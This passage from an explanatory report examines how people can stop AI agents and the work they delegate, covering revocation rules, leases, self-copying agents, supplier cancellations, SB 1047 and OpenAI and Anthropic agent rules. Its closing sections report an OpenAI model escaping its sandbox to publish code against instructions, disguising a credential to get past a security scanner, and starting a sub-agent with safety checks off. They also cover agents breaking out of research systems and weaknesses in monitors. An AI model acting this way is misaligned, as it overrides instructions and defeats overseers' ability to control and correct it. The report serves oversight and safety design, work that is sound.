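These tests show that the barrier, not the cancellation, stops the late effect. They are too small and artificial to show much else. Each "effect" was an inert entry in a local file, and no test involved a bank, mail server or outside queue. A company would have to build a barrier and receipts for each real service, and the tests don't indicate how much work that would take. The company could probably make its own payments worker check for permission just before each payment. What it could do in the bank's system would depend on what the bank offers.

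### Removing one delegation

Finance may want to withdraw less than its whole permission. It might only want the accounts agent to stop using the payments worker, for example. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for deciding who loses permission when somebody removes one delegation. List every agent that a root can reach through an unbroken chain of delegations. Remove the delegation and make the list again. Then revoke the agents that were on the first list but are missing from the second:

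*revoked = reachable before the cut − reachable after the cut*

Suppose the company's managing director is the root and delegates to an accounts agent (A) and a purchasing agent (B). Both delegate to the payments worker (C), which delegates to a program that emails receipts (D). The director can reach all four before any cut.

| Delegation removed | Still reachable | The rule revokes | Killing everything below the cut revokes |
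|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | A, B, C, D | Nobody | C and D |
| B to C | A, B, C, D | Nobody | C and D |
| Both | A, B | C and D | C and D |

In the first two rows, the simpler method revokes more than it should. A system can also revoke too little. Suppose that B never delegated to C and that D belongs to a subsidiary with its own records. Removing A's delegation to C should now revoke both C and D, but a system that searches only the parent company's records would revoke only C.

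In the last row, removing either delegation alone revokes nobody, so software that worked out the two removals separately and combined the answers would wrongly revoke nobody. Liu and colleagues tried this shortcut on random networks, removing two to four delegations at a time, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The shortcut is most likely to fail in an emergency, when somebody removes many delegations at once.

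Liu and colleagues also replayed delegations recorded from LangGraph workflows. Of 25 combinations of workflow and input, 13 included an agent with more than one parent. Over 1,960 single removals, killing everything below the cut gave the right answer 35.7% of the time, and stopping at the organisation's boundary gave it 49% of the time. The rule itself was right every time, but only because the researchers used it to define the right answer. They also built the workflows for the study, so the error rates may not match those in real companies. Still, shared agents seem common enough in plausible designs for the choice of method to matter.

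Applying the rule takes little time. Finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds in a network of 2,000, and checking the signatures on the evidence took about half a second. A service does this work when a withdrawal arrives, not at every action.

Under the rule, one valid chain of delegation is enough, so a company that requires two approvals would need a different rule. Stopping a worker shared by two agents also requires withdrawing both delegations, and whoever wants it stopped has to know about both. More importantly for queued work, the rule covers which agents may continue but not which tasks they may finish. After A loses its delegation, C is still entitled to act for B, but A's refund may still be in C's queue. Stopping that refund requires a barrier of the kind Zhu and Wang describe.

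### Permissions that lapse

Notice that a permission has been withdrawn must also reach every service, a problem Liu and colleagues leave to others. A lease avoids this problem because it is a permission that expires after a set time unless somebody renews it, so a job can lose its permission even when no stop command gets through.

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) applies the idea to large groups of sub-agents. Its heartbeats go from the parent agent to the sub-agents, whereas Temporal's go from a running task to its controller. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message that identifies the current ten-second period, and each sub-agent must attach a recent one to every request it makes. The service that receives the request checks the signature and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than about 30 seconds old. When the parent stops, the heartbeats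 stop too, and the sub-agents' requests are soon refused without anyone having to find the sub-agents. The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the check works even if the network connection to the control system has failed.

With these settings, a sub-agent can act for at most 40 seconds after its parent stops, plus any difference between the clocks. This is ten seconds longer than the age limit because the service measures age in whole ten-second periods. In testing, the longest delay was 39.2 seconds. Deochake calls this a 90-fold improvement on ordinary access tokens, a figure that assumes the tokens last an hour. Compared with certificates that last five minutes, the improvement is about sevenfold.

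Deochake also tried the method on sub-agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini. After the parent of five busy workers stopped, workers with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 45 seconds, and their tokens would have stayed valid for most of an hour. Workers that needed heartbeats made 48 more calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a group of 49 agents on four levels, every descendant lost access within 16 seconds. Deochake also planted an instruction for one sub-agent to ignore authentication errors. The sub-agent kept trying to act, but all ten attempts failed. The checks added 0.7% to the running time of ordinary tasks.

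The 48 extra calls show that a fast agent can do a lot in a short time. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives the arithmetic:

*most actions after withdrawal = actions per second × length of the lease in seconds*

An agent that acts 100 times a second on a one-minute lease could take 6,000 more actions after its permission is withdrawn. Parakhin proposes limiting the number of actions instead. If an agent must ask for permission again after every 50 actions, it can take at most 50 after a withdrawal, however fast it works. In a simulation with no real agents, the lease allowed exactly 6,000 actions and the limit allowed exactly 50. The limit applies to each permission separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 actions each could still take 500. It also doesn't expire, so a forgotten job with 40 actions left could use them next year. It therefore makes sense to combine the limit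 with a lease.

Leases have their own drawback, because a failure in the control system has the same effect on a service as a deliberate stop. Deochake acknowledges that a healthy group of agents would freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, which critical work could not tolerate. Occasional missed heartbeats do little harm. In a simulation where 10% of them were lost, services wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests.

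Deochake suggests three ways to reduce false stops further: send each heartbeat by two routes, allow a grace period, or give sub-agents a stock of heartbeats for future use. Deochake says these don't weaken safety, but that seems right only for the two routes. A grace period extends how long an orphan can act, as the paper's formula shows. A stock of heartbeats does too, unless somebody can tell every service to stop accepting them. A sub-agent that holds heartbeats for the next five minutes can use them for five minutes after its parent stops.

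Scheduled work also needs heartbeats from something the company expects to be running at night, such as a control service that finance manages, rather than from the parent agent. The accounts agent might set up the nightly job in the afternoon and finish its session at six. If the job depended on the agent's heartbeats, the two o'clock run would never start.

### One minute or one day

The choice of lease length trades late stops against false ones. With a lease of length *L*, an abandoned job can act for at most *L* after its last renewal. A control outage longer than *L* stops good work too, and a shorter outage can do the same if it begins just before a renewal was due. The job is certain to survive only an outage shorter than this:

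*safe outage = L − time between renewals*

Suppose the nightly run starts at two, lasts 20 minutes and posts 20 entries a minute. Finance's control service automatically renews the job's lease while the job is on a list of approved work. The service either renews a one-minute lease every 20 seconds or renews a one-day lease at half past every hour. The safe outage, meaning the longest the service can be down without any risk of the lease expiring, is 40 seconds in the first case and 23 hours in the second. In the table, the job can be stopped only by its lease expiring.

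| What happens | One-minute lease | One-day lease |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk removes the job from the list at 6 p.m. | No more entries | One more full run, 400 entries |
| A clerk removes it at 2.10 a.m. | At most 20 more entries | The remaining 200 entries |
| The control service fails from 2.05 to 2.10 a.m. | The run halts by 2.06 and can't resume before 2.10 | No effect |
| The control service fails from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m. | The run never starts | No effect |
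| The control service fails for two days from 6 p.m. | Both runs are lost | The first run goes ahead and the second is lost |

For entries in the company's own books, a one-day lease looks better. If the job stops late, the worst result is one night of entries, which the company can reverse, while a one-minute lease makes every run depend on a second system that must work without interruption overnight. The one-minute lease looks better if the job sends payments, because an extra run could cost the company money and a delayed payment might matter less than a wrong one. The company could also give one job two leases, one day for reading bank data and one minute for making payments.

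A long lease is less risky if finance has another way to stop the job. If the clerk can delete the two o'clock entry or block the job from the ledger, finance can stop it quickly and needs the one-day limit only when those controls fail. The limit still works when nobody can reach the job.

Neither lease in the table would stop a job everyone had forgotten, because the control service would keep renewing the lease. Automatic renewal protects against crashes and lost connections, but a person still has to decide that the work is worth continuing. The job's place on the approved list could lapse every three months unless a person confirmed it. If each confirmation took a minute, that would be four minutes a year per job.

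### When the agent is replaced or copied

An agent that rewrites itself raises a different problem, because the new version may claim the old version's permission. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and run as a single copy. It produces two improved versions, and each passes its review and receives the original's permission. Together they can spend 200 units and run as two copies, although nobody approved an increase.

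Zhu and Wang treat permission as something that an agent can hand over or divide but never copy. A ledger outside the agent's control tracks it. If the original agent has already used 30 of its 100 units, it can hand over at most 70.

| What happens | Permission afterwards |
|---|---|
| A new version replaces the agent | At most 70 for the new version, none for the old one |
| The agent splits into two versions | 70 between them, such as 40 and 30, and none for the original |
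| Someone restores an earlier version | At most 70, because the 30 is still spent |
| Someone revokes the original's permission | None for any version descended from it |

The ledger has to replace an old version with a new one in a single step. If it activated the new version before shutting out the old one, a crash in between could leave both able to spend. Restoring old code creates a new version with a new number, even if the code is identical, so a rollback can't bring back a spent budget or a withdrawn permission.

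Revoking an ancestor's permission also works on versions that nobody can find. If a later version is offline at the time, the ledger rejects its next protected action because its permission descends from the revoked one. The work can start again under a new permission from an independent source, but only after every earlier version has lost the ability to act. This helps with the case that worried Soares and colleagues, a successor that no longer obeys. Finance may be unable to make such a version obey, but it can stop it from spending money or posting entries.

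Dividing a budget doesn't prevent every harmful combination. One version might have permission to read customers' bank details while another has permission to email outsiders. Neither could leak the details alone, but together they could. Zhu and Wang therefore require a single permission to cover the whole action, including the data, the recipient and the purpose. This works only if the ledger accurately records where the data in an email came from, which may be hard once a language model has rewritten that data.

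The tests were again small. A prototype gave the expected answer in 32 cases. The researchers ran each case through two interfaces and repeated the cases with one modified agent from each of two public projects. The prototype doesn't verify who sends it a request, which a working system would need to do.

The prototype is also stricter than the theory behind it, which allows a fixed number of active versions to hold permission for a given type of action. The prototype allows only one, so if the accounts agent split into eight versions to finish sooner, only one could post entries. A company that wanted all eight to post would need software that allows eight holders.

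## Work handed to another organisation's system

A company can add a permission check to its own payments worker, but not to a supplier's computers. Suppose a factory uses an AI purchasing agent to keep spare parts in stock. The agent negotiates with a supplier's AI agent and orders $4,000 of bearings. Forty minutes later, the factory manager finds that the purchasing agent misread the stock records and tells it to stop. The supplier's system is already preparing the order, and the manager can't shut that system down.

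Strict inheritance, read literally, forbids this order and the accounts agent's call to the credit-note service. It would also forbid the agent from hiring a courier. This seems absurd, since human buyers place orders and hire couriers every day, and nobody thinks they have escaped their employer's control because a delivery is under way. A switch that let one customer halt the supplier's warehouse would also delay every other customer's orders.

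The worry behind the rule is more reasonable, because an agent that can hand any work to outsiders can get around limits on what it runs itself. It could rent a server and start a copy of itself there, or give the supplier's agent the factory's card number and a standing instruction to reorder every week. A courier's authority from the factory ends when the parcel is delivered, but a supplier's agent that holds the card number can keep spending the factory's money long after the purchasing agent has stopped.

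The risk depends on how much an outside system can still do on the factory's permission after the manager tries to withdraw it. A single order puts $4,000 at risk. If the supplier takes eight weeks to act on a cancellation, weekly orders of the same size put $32,000 at risk. A card with a total limit of $10,000 would cover only two of those orders, whatever the supplier did.

Some of this work is already automated. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department in August 2026, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits. People still handle the suppliers' side, but the paper predicts that agents will soon negotiate with each other.

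### What a cancel request promises

Two open protocols cover most of what an agent would need for the bearings order. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and services, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. The factory can request a cancellation through either protocol, but neither guarantees that the request will succeed.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension handles calls that take too long to answer at once. The supplier's server returns a task number, which the factory's agent can use to check progress or send a cancel request. The server must acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work immediately, or at all. The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and may end up as "completed".

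Some smaller rules make it harder to find out what happened. The factory's agent may delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancel request, and could then lose the number it needs to check whether the bearings are still coming. A task can also have a time limit. Once the limit passes, the server may mark the task as failed and delete it, but unlike with a lease, nothing requires the underlying work to end. The server also chooses whether to create a task at all, and if it doesn't, the agent has nothing to cancel.

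These rules may change. Tasks began as an experimental part of the main Model Context Protocol in November 2025. The proposal *2663 tasks extension* moved them into a separate extension so that developers could revise them as they gained experience.

The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* provides a little more. The supplier's agent tries to cancel the task, though success isn't guaranteed, and returns the task's updated state instead of an empty acknowledgement. If the task has already finished, the factory gets an error. As in MCP, the supplier's agent can answer a simple request without creating a task.

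The A2A protocol is now fairly settled. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026 and that more than 150 organisations support the protocol. By design, the factory's agent can see the supplier's agent's public description, the task number and the task's state, but not that agent's tools, memory or plans. If the state changes to "cancelled", the factory has to trust the supplier that work has stopped, and it can't see whether any subcontractor the supplier's agent hired has stopped too.

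Suppliers have good reason not to honour every cancel request, since the factory could otherwise cancel after the supplier had cut the steel to size. Zhu and Wang accept that cancellation has to be cooperative once work has entered another system or can't be undone. How much a cancel request can achieve depends on how far the work has got. A proposed order is easy to discard, while an accepted one may already be in a queue that survives a restart. An order in progress may have passed credentials to other systems, and one that is nearly complete may finish before the request arrives.

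### What a supplier could offer as evidence

An acknowledgement shows only that the supplier received the request. Zhu and Wang name four things an outside system could provide to help establish that work has stopped, though none is always enough on its own.

| What the supplier provides | In the parts order | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The factory can look up the order's status | The status may change after the lookup |
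| Barrier | The supplier refuses new requests under the withdrawn permission | What it accepted before the barrier went up |
| Expiry | The supplier refuses any order it hasn't accepted by 6 p.m. | What it accepted before 6 p.m. |
| Final receipt | The supplier confirms that this order has shipped or will never ship | The state of any other orders |

An outside system that provides none of them is an opaque endpoint, and Zhu and Wang conclude that it can't contribute to a proof that work has stopped. As with the queued refund, hearing nothing doesn't show that the work has stopped, because the supplier may have lost the order or may be about to ship it.

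This limits what the factory can prove, but it can still place the order. Many suppliers already provide something close to this evidence through order tracking, cancellation deadlines and dispatch notices. The factory could prefer those suppliers, though it would have fewer to choose from and might pay more. If only a small workshop with no order system makes the part, the factory can treat the $4,000 as spent when it sends the order, so that it knows the most it can lose even though it still can't stop the workshop.

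### Narrower permission at each handover

The factory has more control over the permissions it hands out than over the systems that receive them. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, describe a monitor that sits outside the language model and checks every action that moves data. Each permission names its holder and purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the permitted recipients, and how many more times agents may pass it on. When an agent delegates, the new permission must satisfy:

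*new data, operations and recipients ⊆ old ones*

*new purpose within the old one*

*handovers left < handovers left before*

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the new list is also on the old one. Suppose the purchasing agent can read supplier contracts and start a sub-agent to format orders. The sub-agent gets permission to use only part numbers and quantities, and to send its work only to the purchasing agent. If a supplier's message contains a hidden instruction to email the contracts to a rival, the monitor blocks the email because the rival isn't a permitted recipient. Revoking a permission also cancels every permission derived from it, as in *AgentKernel*.

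Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the monitor on 45 attacks across five kinds of office work. One openly available model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 cases and another did so in 44, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In a separate test of 90 longer conversations, the monitor reduced the leakage rate from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed all their tasks. Each check took microseconds, so the delay doesn't justify leaving the monitor out.

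The monitor still depends on somebody setting the first permission correctly. If the factory mistakenly lists the rival as a permitted recipient, the monitor will let the contracts through.

The paper's Proposition 1 states a more basic limit. A permission check that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends can't prevent leaks to a permitted recipient outside the system. For example, a negotiating agent has to know that the factory will pay up to $47 a bearing, and it has to send offers to the supplier. "We offer $38" and "we can go up to $47" have the same sender, recipient, purpose and type of data, so a monitor that checks only those things must allow both messages or block both.

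A supplier is nearly always a recipient of this kind, so the limit applies to most work that agents hand to other companies. Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore recommend adding checks on content and rules for what information may leave. Spending needs similar checks, because a permission that names the supplier but sets no amount allows an order for 15,000 bearings as readily as one for 150.

### What existing software leaves out

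In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked three agent frameworks and MCP's permission rules against eight requirements for safe delegation. The table shows what each provides by default.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every permission to a person | No | Partly |
| Narrow permission at each handover | No | No |
| Make a stolen credential useless elsewhere | No | Partly |
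| Issue short-lived credentials | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Pass on revocations promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a tamper-evident record | No | No |
| Decide permissions outside the model | No | Partly |

The evidence behind the columns varies. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. In another of the paper's tables, MCP gets no credit for replacing keys or passing on revocations and partial credit for its records, so the "partly" entries are debatable. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells software to fill these gaps. But according to both tables, MCP doesn't narrow permission at each handover, and the factory would need that narrowing most.

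Their own solution is a broker, a separate program that issues a new credential at each handover. The credential covers only the delegated task, expires soon and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker also checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated cases, an attacker who took over a sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 of the 8,100 actions with the broker and all of them without it. The gap is this large mostly because the comparison system gave every sub-agent one credential that allowed every action. The broker also rejected 200,000 forged credentials and resisted 11 direct attacks, and it took about 2.6 microseconds per decision.

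The factory can run such a broker for its own agents, but the protection extends into the supplier's systems only if the supplier checks the factory's credentials. Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard that combines narrowing, short life, a fixed holder and checks outside the model at every handover. The factory would therefore have to negotiate the arrangement with each supplier, which might be worthwhile for a large supplier but probably not for a $4,000 order.

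### Checking again before the deal closes

Narrow permission doesn't help if an agent relies on an outdated version of it. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days, during which the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked the limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company must now use the marketplace's dispute process to try to get out of the deal.

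The framework recommends checking permission again at every privileged action. This would have prevented the purchase, because the company could have refused its own agent's final commitment without anyone having to stop the seller's agent. The check could be automatic, with a person approving only large purchases. The framework also suggests that the agents exchange a structured statement of the terms before they commit, which people and monitoring software could then check.

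Another suggestion is a clearance period, a short time after the agreement when either company can withdraw. If the bearings order had a one-hour clearance period, the factory manager could still cancel it after forty minutes. The supplier would have to agree to this in advance, and every order would start an hour later. The delay hardly matters for spare parts, but it would make the arrangement useless for an agent that buys electricity minute by minute.

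### A stop signal across the boundary

The framework recommends backups to the stop signal that passes down the chain, for sub-agents that outlive their supervisor. Each sub-agent should have a limited lifespan, and the platform should cap how many can run at once and how many resources they can use. A single organisation can enforce all these controls itself.

A factory's controls on a sub-agent work less well when the sub-agent belongs to a supplier. A stop signal becomes a cancel request, which the supplier may ignore. A limit on how long the agent can run works only if the supplier enforces it. A cap on spending still works if the factory's own bank enforces it, because the supplier's agent can't charge the factory's card after the money runs out. The factory should therefore send the stop signal but rely on the limits it can enforce without the supplier's help.

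Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose sending warnings in both directions between an agent and the agents it delegates to. If an attacker takes over a purchasing agent, the agents it has delegated to may lose some of their permissions, even though their credentials are still valid. If one of those agents reads a malicious message, the system reassesses the purchasing agent's related work, while other work can continue. Khan and Syed support the design with worked examples, and don't assume that anyone can instantly interrupt actions spread across several systems.

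For this to work, the factory and supplier would have to share reliable information about their agents. The system refuses a request when required information is missing or out of date, so a broken link to the supplier could block good orders as well as bad ones. Companies may also be reluctant to tell their customers that somebody has compromised their agents.

### California's shutdown clause

California's legislature faced a similar problem in 2024, when it considered what an AI developer should be able to shut down. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. In the version introduced in February, this covered the model, all its copies and all models derived from it. It applied to computers in a person's custody, control or possession, including rented ones, but it was unclear whose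 computers this meant.

The breadth of the clause alarmed supporters of open models. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't switch off the copies that other people download. If the duty covered those copies, developers could comply only by keeping the weights private.

Wiener responded in June with amendments that limited the shutdown duty to models in the developer's control. The final text defined a full shutdown as ending the model's training and stopping the model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". Derivatives included unmodified copies, many fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software. A developer that ran the model on its own servers would have had to be able to cut off every customer, but it would have had no duty to shut down a copy on somebody else's machine.

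The dispute continued despite the narrower clause. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August that programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody might shut down. That concern still applied to models that developers hosted, though the final wording seems to have resolved it for downloaded copies.

The bill also required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer used to train or run models. This put a duty on the company that controlled the machines, which is more practical than asking a developer to control computers it doesn't own. The final text required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

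Even the February version would not have been strict inheritance, because it covered only models, not the work they had started. If the factory's purchasing agent ran on a hosted model, the developer could have stopped the agent by shutting down the model, but the supplier would still have shipped the bearings.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings. California's later law, SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't revive SB 1047's shutdown duty. The EU's AI Act requires a way to stop high-risk systems, but this doesn't cover orders they have already placed with other companies. To cancel those orders, the factory has to rely on whatever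 rights its contract or ordinary commercial law provides.

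## How OpenAI and Anthropic govern agents that work unattended

A contract can bind the factory's supplier but doesn't affect how the factory's own agent behaves at night, which depends partly on the rules its developer trained it to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the models in its products should behave, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does the same for Claude. Neither company requires strict inheritance, though OpenAI comes close for sub-agents.

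OpenAI writes that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic writes that Claude may fall short of the constitution's ideals. The rules therefore describe how each company wants an unattended agent to behave, and OpenAI's problems in 2026 give some idea of what happens when an agent behaves differently.

### OpenAI's agreed scope

OpenAI doesn't want users to approve every step. It considers this impractical for long tasks and again warns about rubber-stamping. Instead, the assistant and the user agree on a scope in advance, much as a consulting firm does with a client. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money and data it may use, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, an assistant has 24 hours and a budget of $4,000 to book a business trip to London. The assistant must stay within the scope even if a step outside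 it would seem better for the user, but it can ask for a wider one.

Every scope must also include a "shutdown timer", after which the agent does nothing more until somebody confirms a new scope. The agent therefore stops even if the finance department forgets about it.

OpenAI treats starting sub-agents as a high-risk activity, alongside hacking and self-modification, and forbids it without explicit authorisation. An assistant that delegates must ensure that its sub-agents, any third parties, and their own sub-agents keep to the same scope and "respect any subsequent changes, including stop-work requests". Developers and users can't override these rules. This is strict inheritance for sub-agents, and it covers changes to the work as well as stopping it, which is more than the 2015 shutdown problem required.

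The rules date from September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to them in the three later updates, the last in August 2026.

The main gap is in how the rules treat ordinary programs. The delegation rule covers sub-agents and third parties, and a matching program that runs at two every night is neither. The timer applies to the assistant, so the program could keep running on schedule after the assistant stops without breaking either rule. OpenAI does tell the assistant to minimise lasting side effects, and to prepare for a sudden shutdown by backing up its work and recording what it has done. The record would help the finance department find the schedule, but somebody would still have to read the record and delete the schedule.

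OpenAI's wording seems too strict for work delegated to third parties. No customer can ensure that a supplier will honour a stop-work request, so an assistant that took the rule literally could delegate almost nothing to another company. OpenAI presumably doesn't mean to forbid ordinary purchases, since the assistant in its own example books flights and a hotel. But it doesn't explain how to distinguish buying something from delegating work, and an agent that orders custom-made bearings is arguably doing both.

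An assistant can also ensure only what its software lets it control. OpenAI suggests recording each scope in a standard form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform running the agent can check and enforce it. If the platform refused every request after the latest time, the time limit would hold even for an agent that ignored it.

### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

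Anthropic sets fewer limits in advance. In its constitution, the company asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may object to a correction, but it may not resist by lying, sabotaging work or escaping monitoring, or help other AIs, including copies of itself, to do so. Claude would plainly break these rules if it built a sub-agent to survive a shutdown.

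When Claude directs other agents, it relates to them roughly as a user or business customer relates to Claude. When it helps build an AI model, it should follow the intentions of the people it works for and keep both the work and the model understandable to them. Being able to understand the model and the work makes it easier to spot a model that needs stopping, but doesn't by itself provide a way to stop it.

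Anthropic recognises that an agent on a long task can lose a lot of time waiting for a person. It wants Claude to look for ways to avoid these delays, such as sending a question and working on something else, or making choices that people can easily see and reverse. Claude should be most willing to wait just before a destructive action.

None of these rules requires a stop command that reaches everything Claude has started. They deal well with deliberate evasion, but an agent can set up a useful nightly job without meaning to undermine anyone and never consider how it will end. That job may end up running with no one responsible for it.

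The gap will matter more as agents work for longer. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* describes agents that choose their own tools and complete whole projects while the user does something else. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that existing models could already do more unattended work than people were giving them. Anthropic concluded that overseeing agents will require new ways to monitor them after release. The study doesn't show how the constitution works in overnight jobs, because even 45 minutes is much shorter than a night.

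### A background program at one in the morning

Suppose the finance department asks the accounts agent to reconcile three years of bank statements by 7 a.m. The agent may read the bank data, run scripts, work on a draft copy of the books and spend up to $50. At 1 a.m. the bank starts limiting downloads. The agent now needs a small program that nobody mentioned, to fetch statements in the background while the agent works on the ones it has.

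OpenAI's rules probably allow the agent to start the program. Under *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an agent should fill in details that its instructions leave out while carefully controlling side effects, and the department has already allowed scripts. The agent should record that the program exists and make it end when the downloads finish. If the program needed a rented server, the agent would need explicit authorisation, because renting one counts as acquiring resources.

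Claude would probably reach the same decision by weighing the delay against the risk. Waiting for a clerk could waste six hours, while the program is temporary and easy to delete, so Claude could start it and leave a message for the morning.

The two approaches differ more if the agent tries to use a sub-agent to investigate mismatches. The table compares both with strict inheritance, assuming nobody has authorised sub-agents.

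| What the agent wants to start | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules | Strict inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download program that ends by 7 a.m. | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed if people can stop it |
| Sub-agent to investigate mismatches | Forbidden until somebody authorises it | Left to Claude's judgement | Allowed if people can stop it and everything it starts |
| Download job that runs every night from now on | Outside the scope, so the agent must ask | Probably a reason to ask | Allowed if people can delete it and end a run |

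In the middle row, OpenAI's rule requires more than strict inheritance does, because the agent needs permission in advance as well as a way to stop the sub-agent. The department could easily avoid the delay by writing "up to three sub-agents, read-only" into the scope the evening before. Anthropic's approach doesn't need this preparation, but the department can't be sure what it will find in the morning.

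Suppose a clerk notices something odd at 3 a.m. and cancels the job. Under either company's rules the agent should stop, but the download program may keep running, depending on how the agent started it. Neither company requires the agent to start the program so that the cancel command stops it too. Strict inheritance would require this, and it should take the agent only seconds. The agent could run the program in a group that one command can end, like the groups Sumner used for Bun's tests.

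### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built to work alone for very long periods behaved when some of the company's staff used it. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment that keeps an agent away from other systems, but this one often looked for a way out.

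In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a technique that significantly improved the result. Its instructions were to post the result only to OpenAI's internal Slack, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit their code publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then publishing the code.

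OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. Stopping the first model could not have undone this. The failure also had little to do with inheritance, because the model broke its instructions directly, without starting anything that outlived it. A gate on all outside connections might have prevented the failure.

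In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been assigned. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
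- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, since earlier instructions tended to fade.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

The user decides whether to continue after an alert, so people review suspicious cases rather than every step. OpenAI then replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

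Two of the low-severity misses involve inheritance. In one, the model started a second coding agent in a mode that skips the usual safety checks, although it could have done the job with the checks on. This gave the sub-agent more freedom than the task required, which is close to what the Model Spec's delegation rules are meant to prevent. In the other, some of the model's own processes had frozen, and it tried to end every process it had permission to end on that machine. The command timed out, but if it had worked, it might have stopped other useful work too, like killing the shared payments worker to block one refund.

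OpenAI doesn't say whether pausing a session also pauses the programs and sub-agents the session started. If not, these could keep running while the agent is paused. OpenAI also gives no figures for the incidents, the false alarms or the length of the pause, which makes the results hard to judge. It does acknowledge that the first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. So strong control did slow some legitimate work, by an unknown amount.

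### The September pause

OpenAI had also paused some work over the summer, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the largest planned training runs stayed on hold after that pause ended.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and then paused training, evaluation and other tool-using work on its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start at about 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September. Unless that is a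 mistake for 20 September, more than two weeks passed before OpenAI paused the work.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they should have been isolated from. OpenAI fixed what it found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reports finding no route to the internet that agents could easily use undetected by its monitors. Frontier training now runs without internet access.

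Outsiders have only partly confirmed this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

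### Which cost more, weak control or strong control?

The competitive argument holds that a company with strict controls loses time to rivals without them. But OpenAI lost time because its controls were too weak. A rough calculation shows how much stronger controls could have slowed its work before they cost more than the pauses:

*break-even slowdown = days lost × chance that stronger controls would have prevented the loss ÷ 365*

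The September pause lasted 11 days and the summer one 14. If stronger controls had been certain to prevent both, they could have slowed the affected work by almost 7% all year without losing more time than the pauses did. If they had only a 50% chance of preventing the pauses, that limit falls to about 3.4%. For the September pause alone, assuming certain prevention, it is 3%. Including the hold on the largest runs and the earlier pause in internal use would raise these figures.

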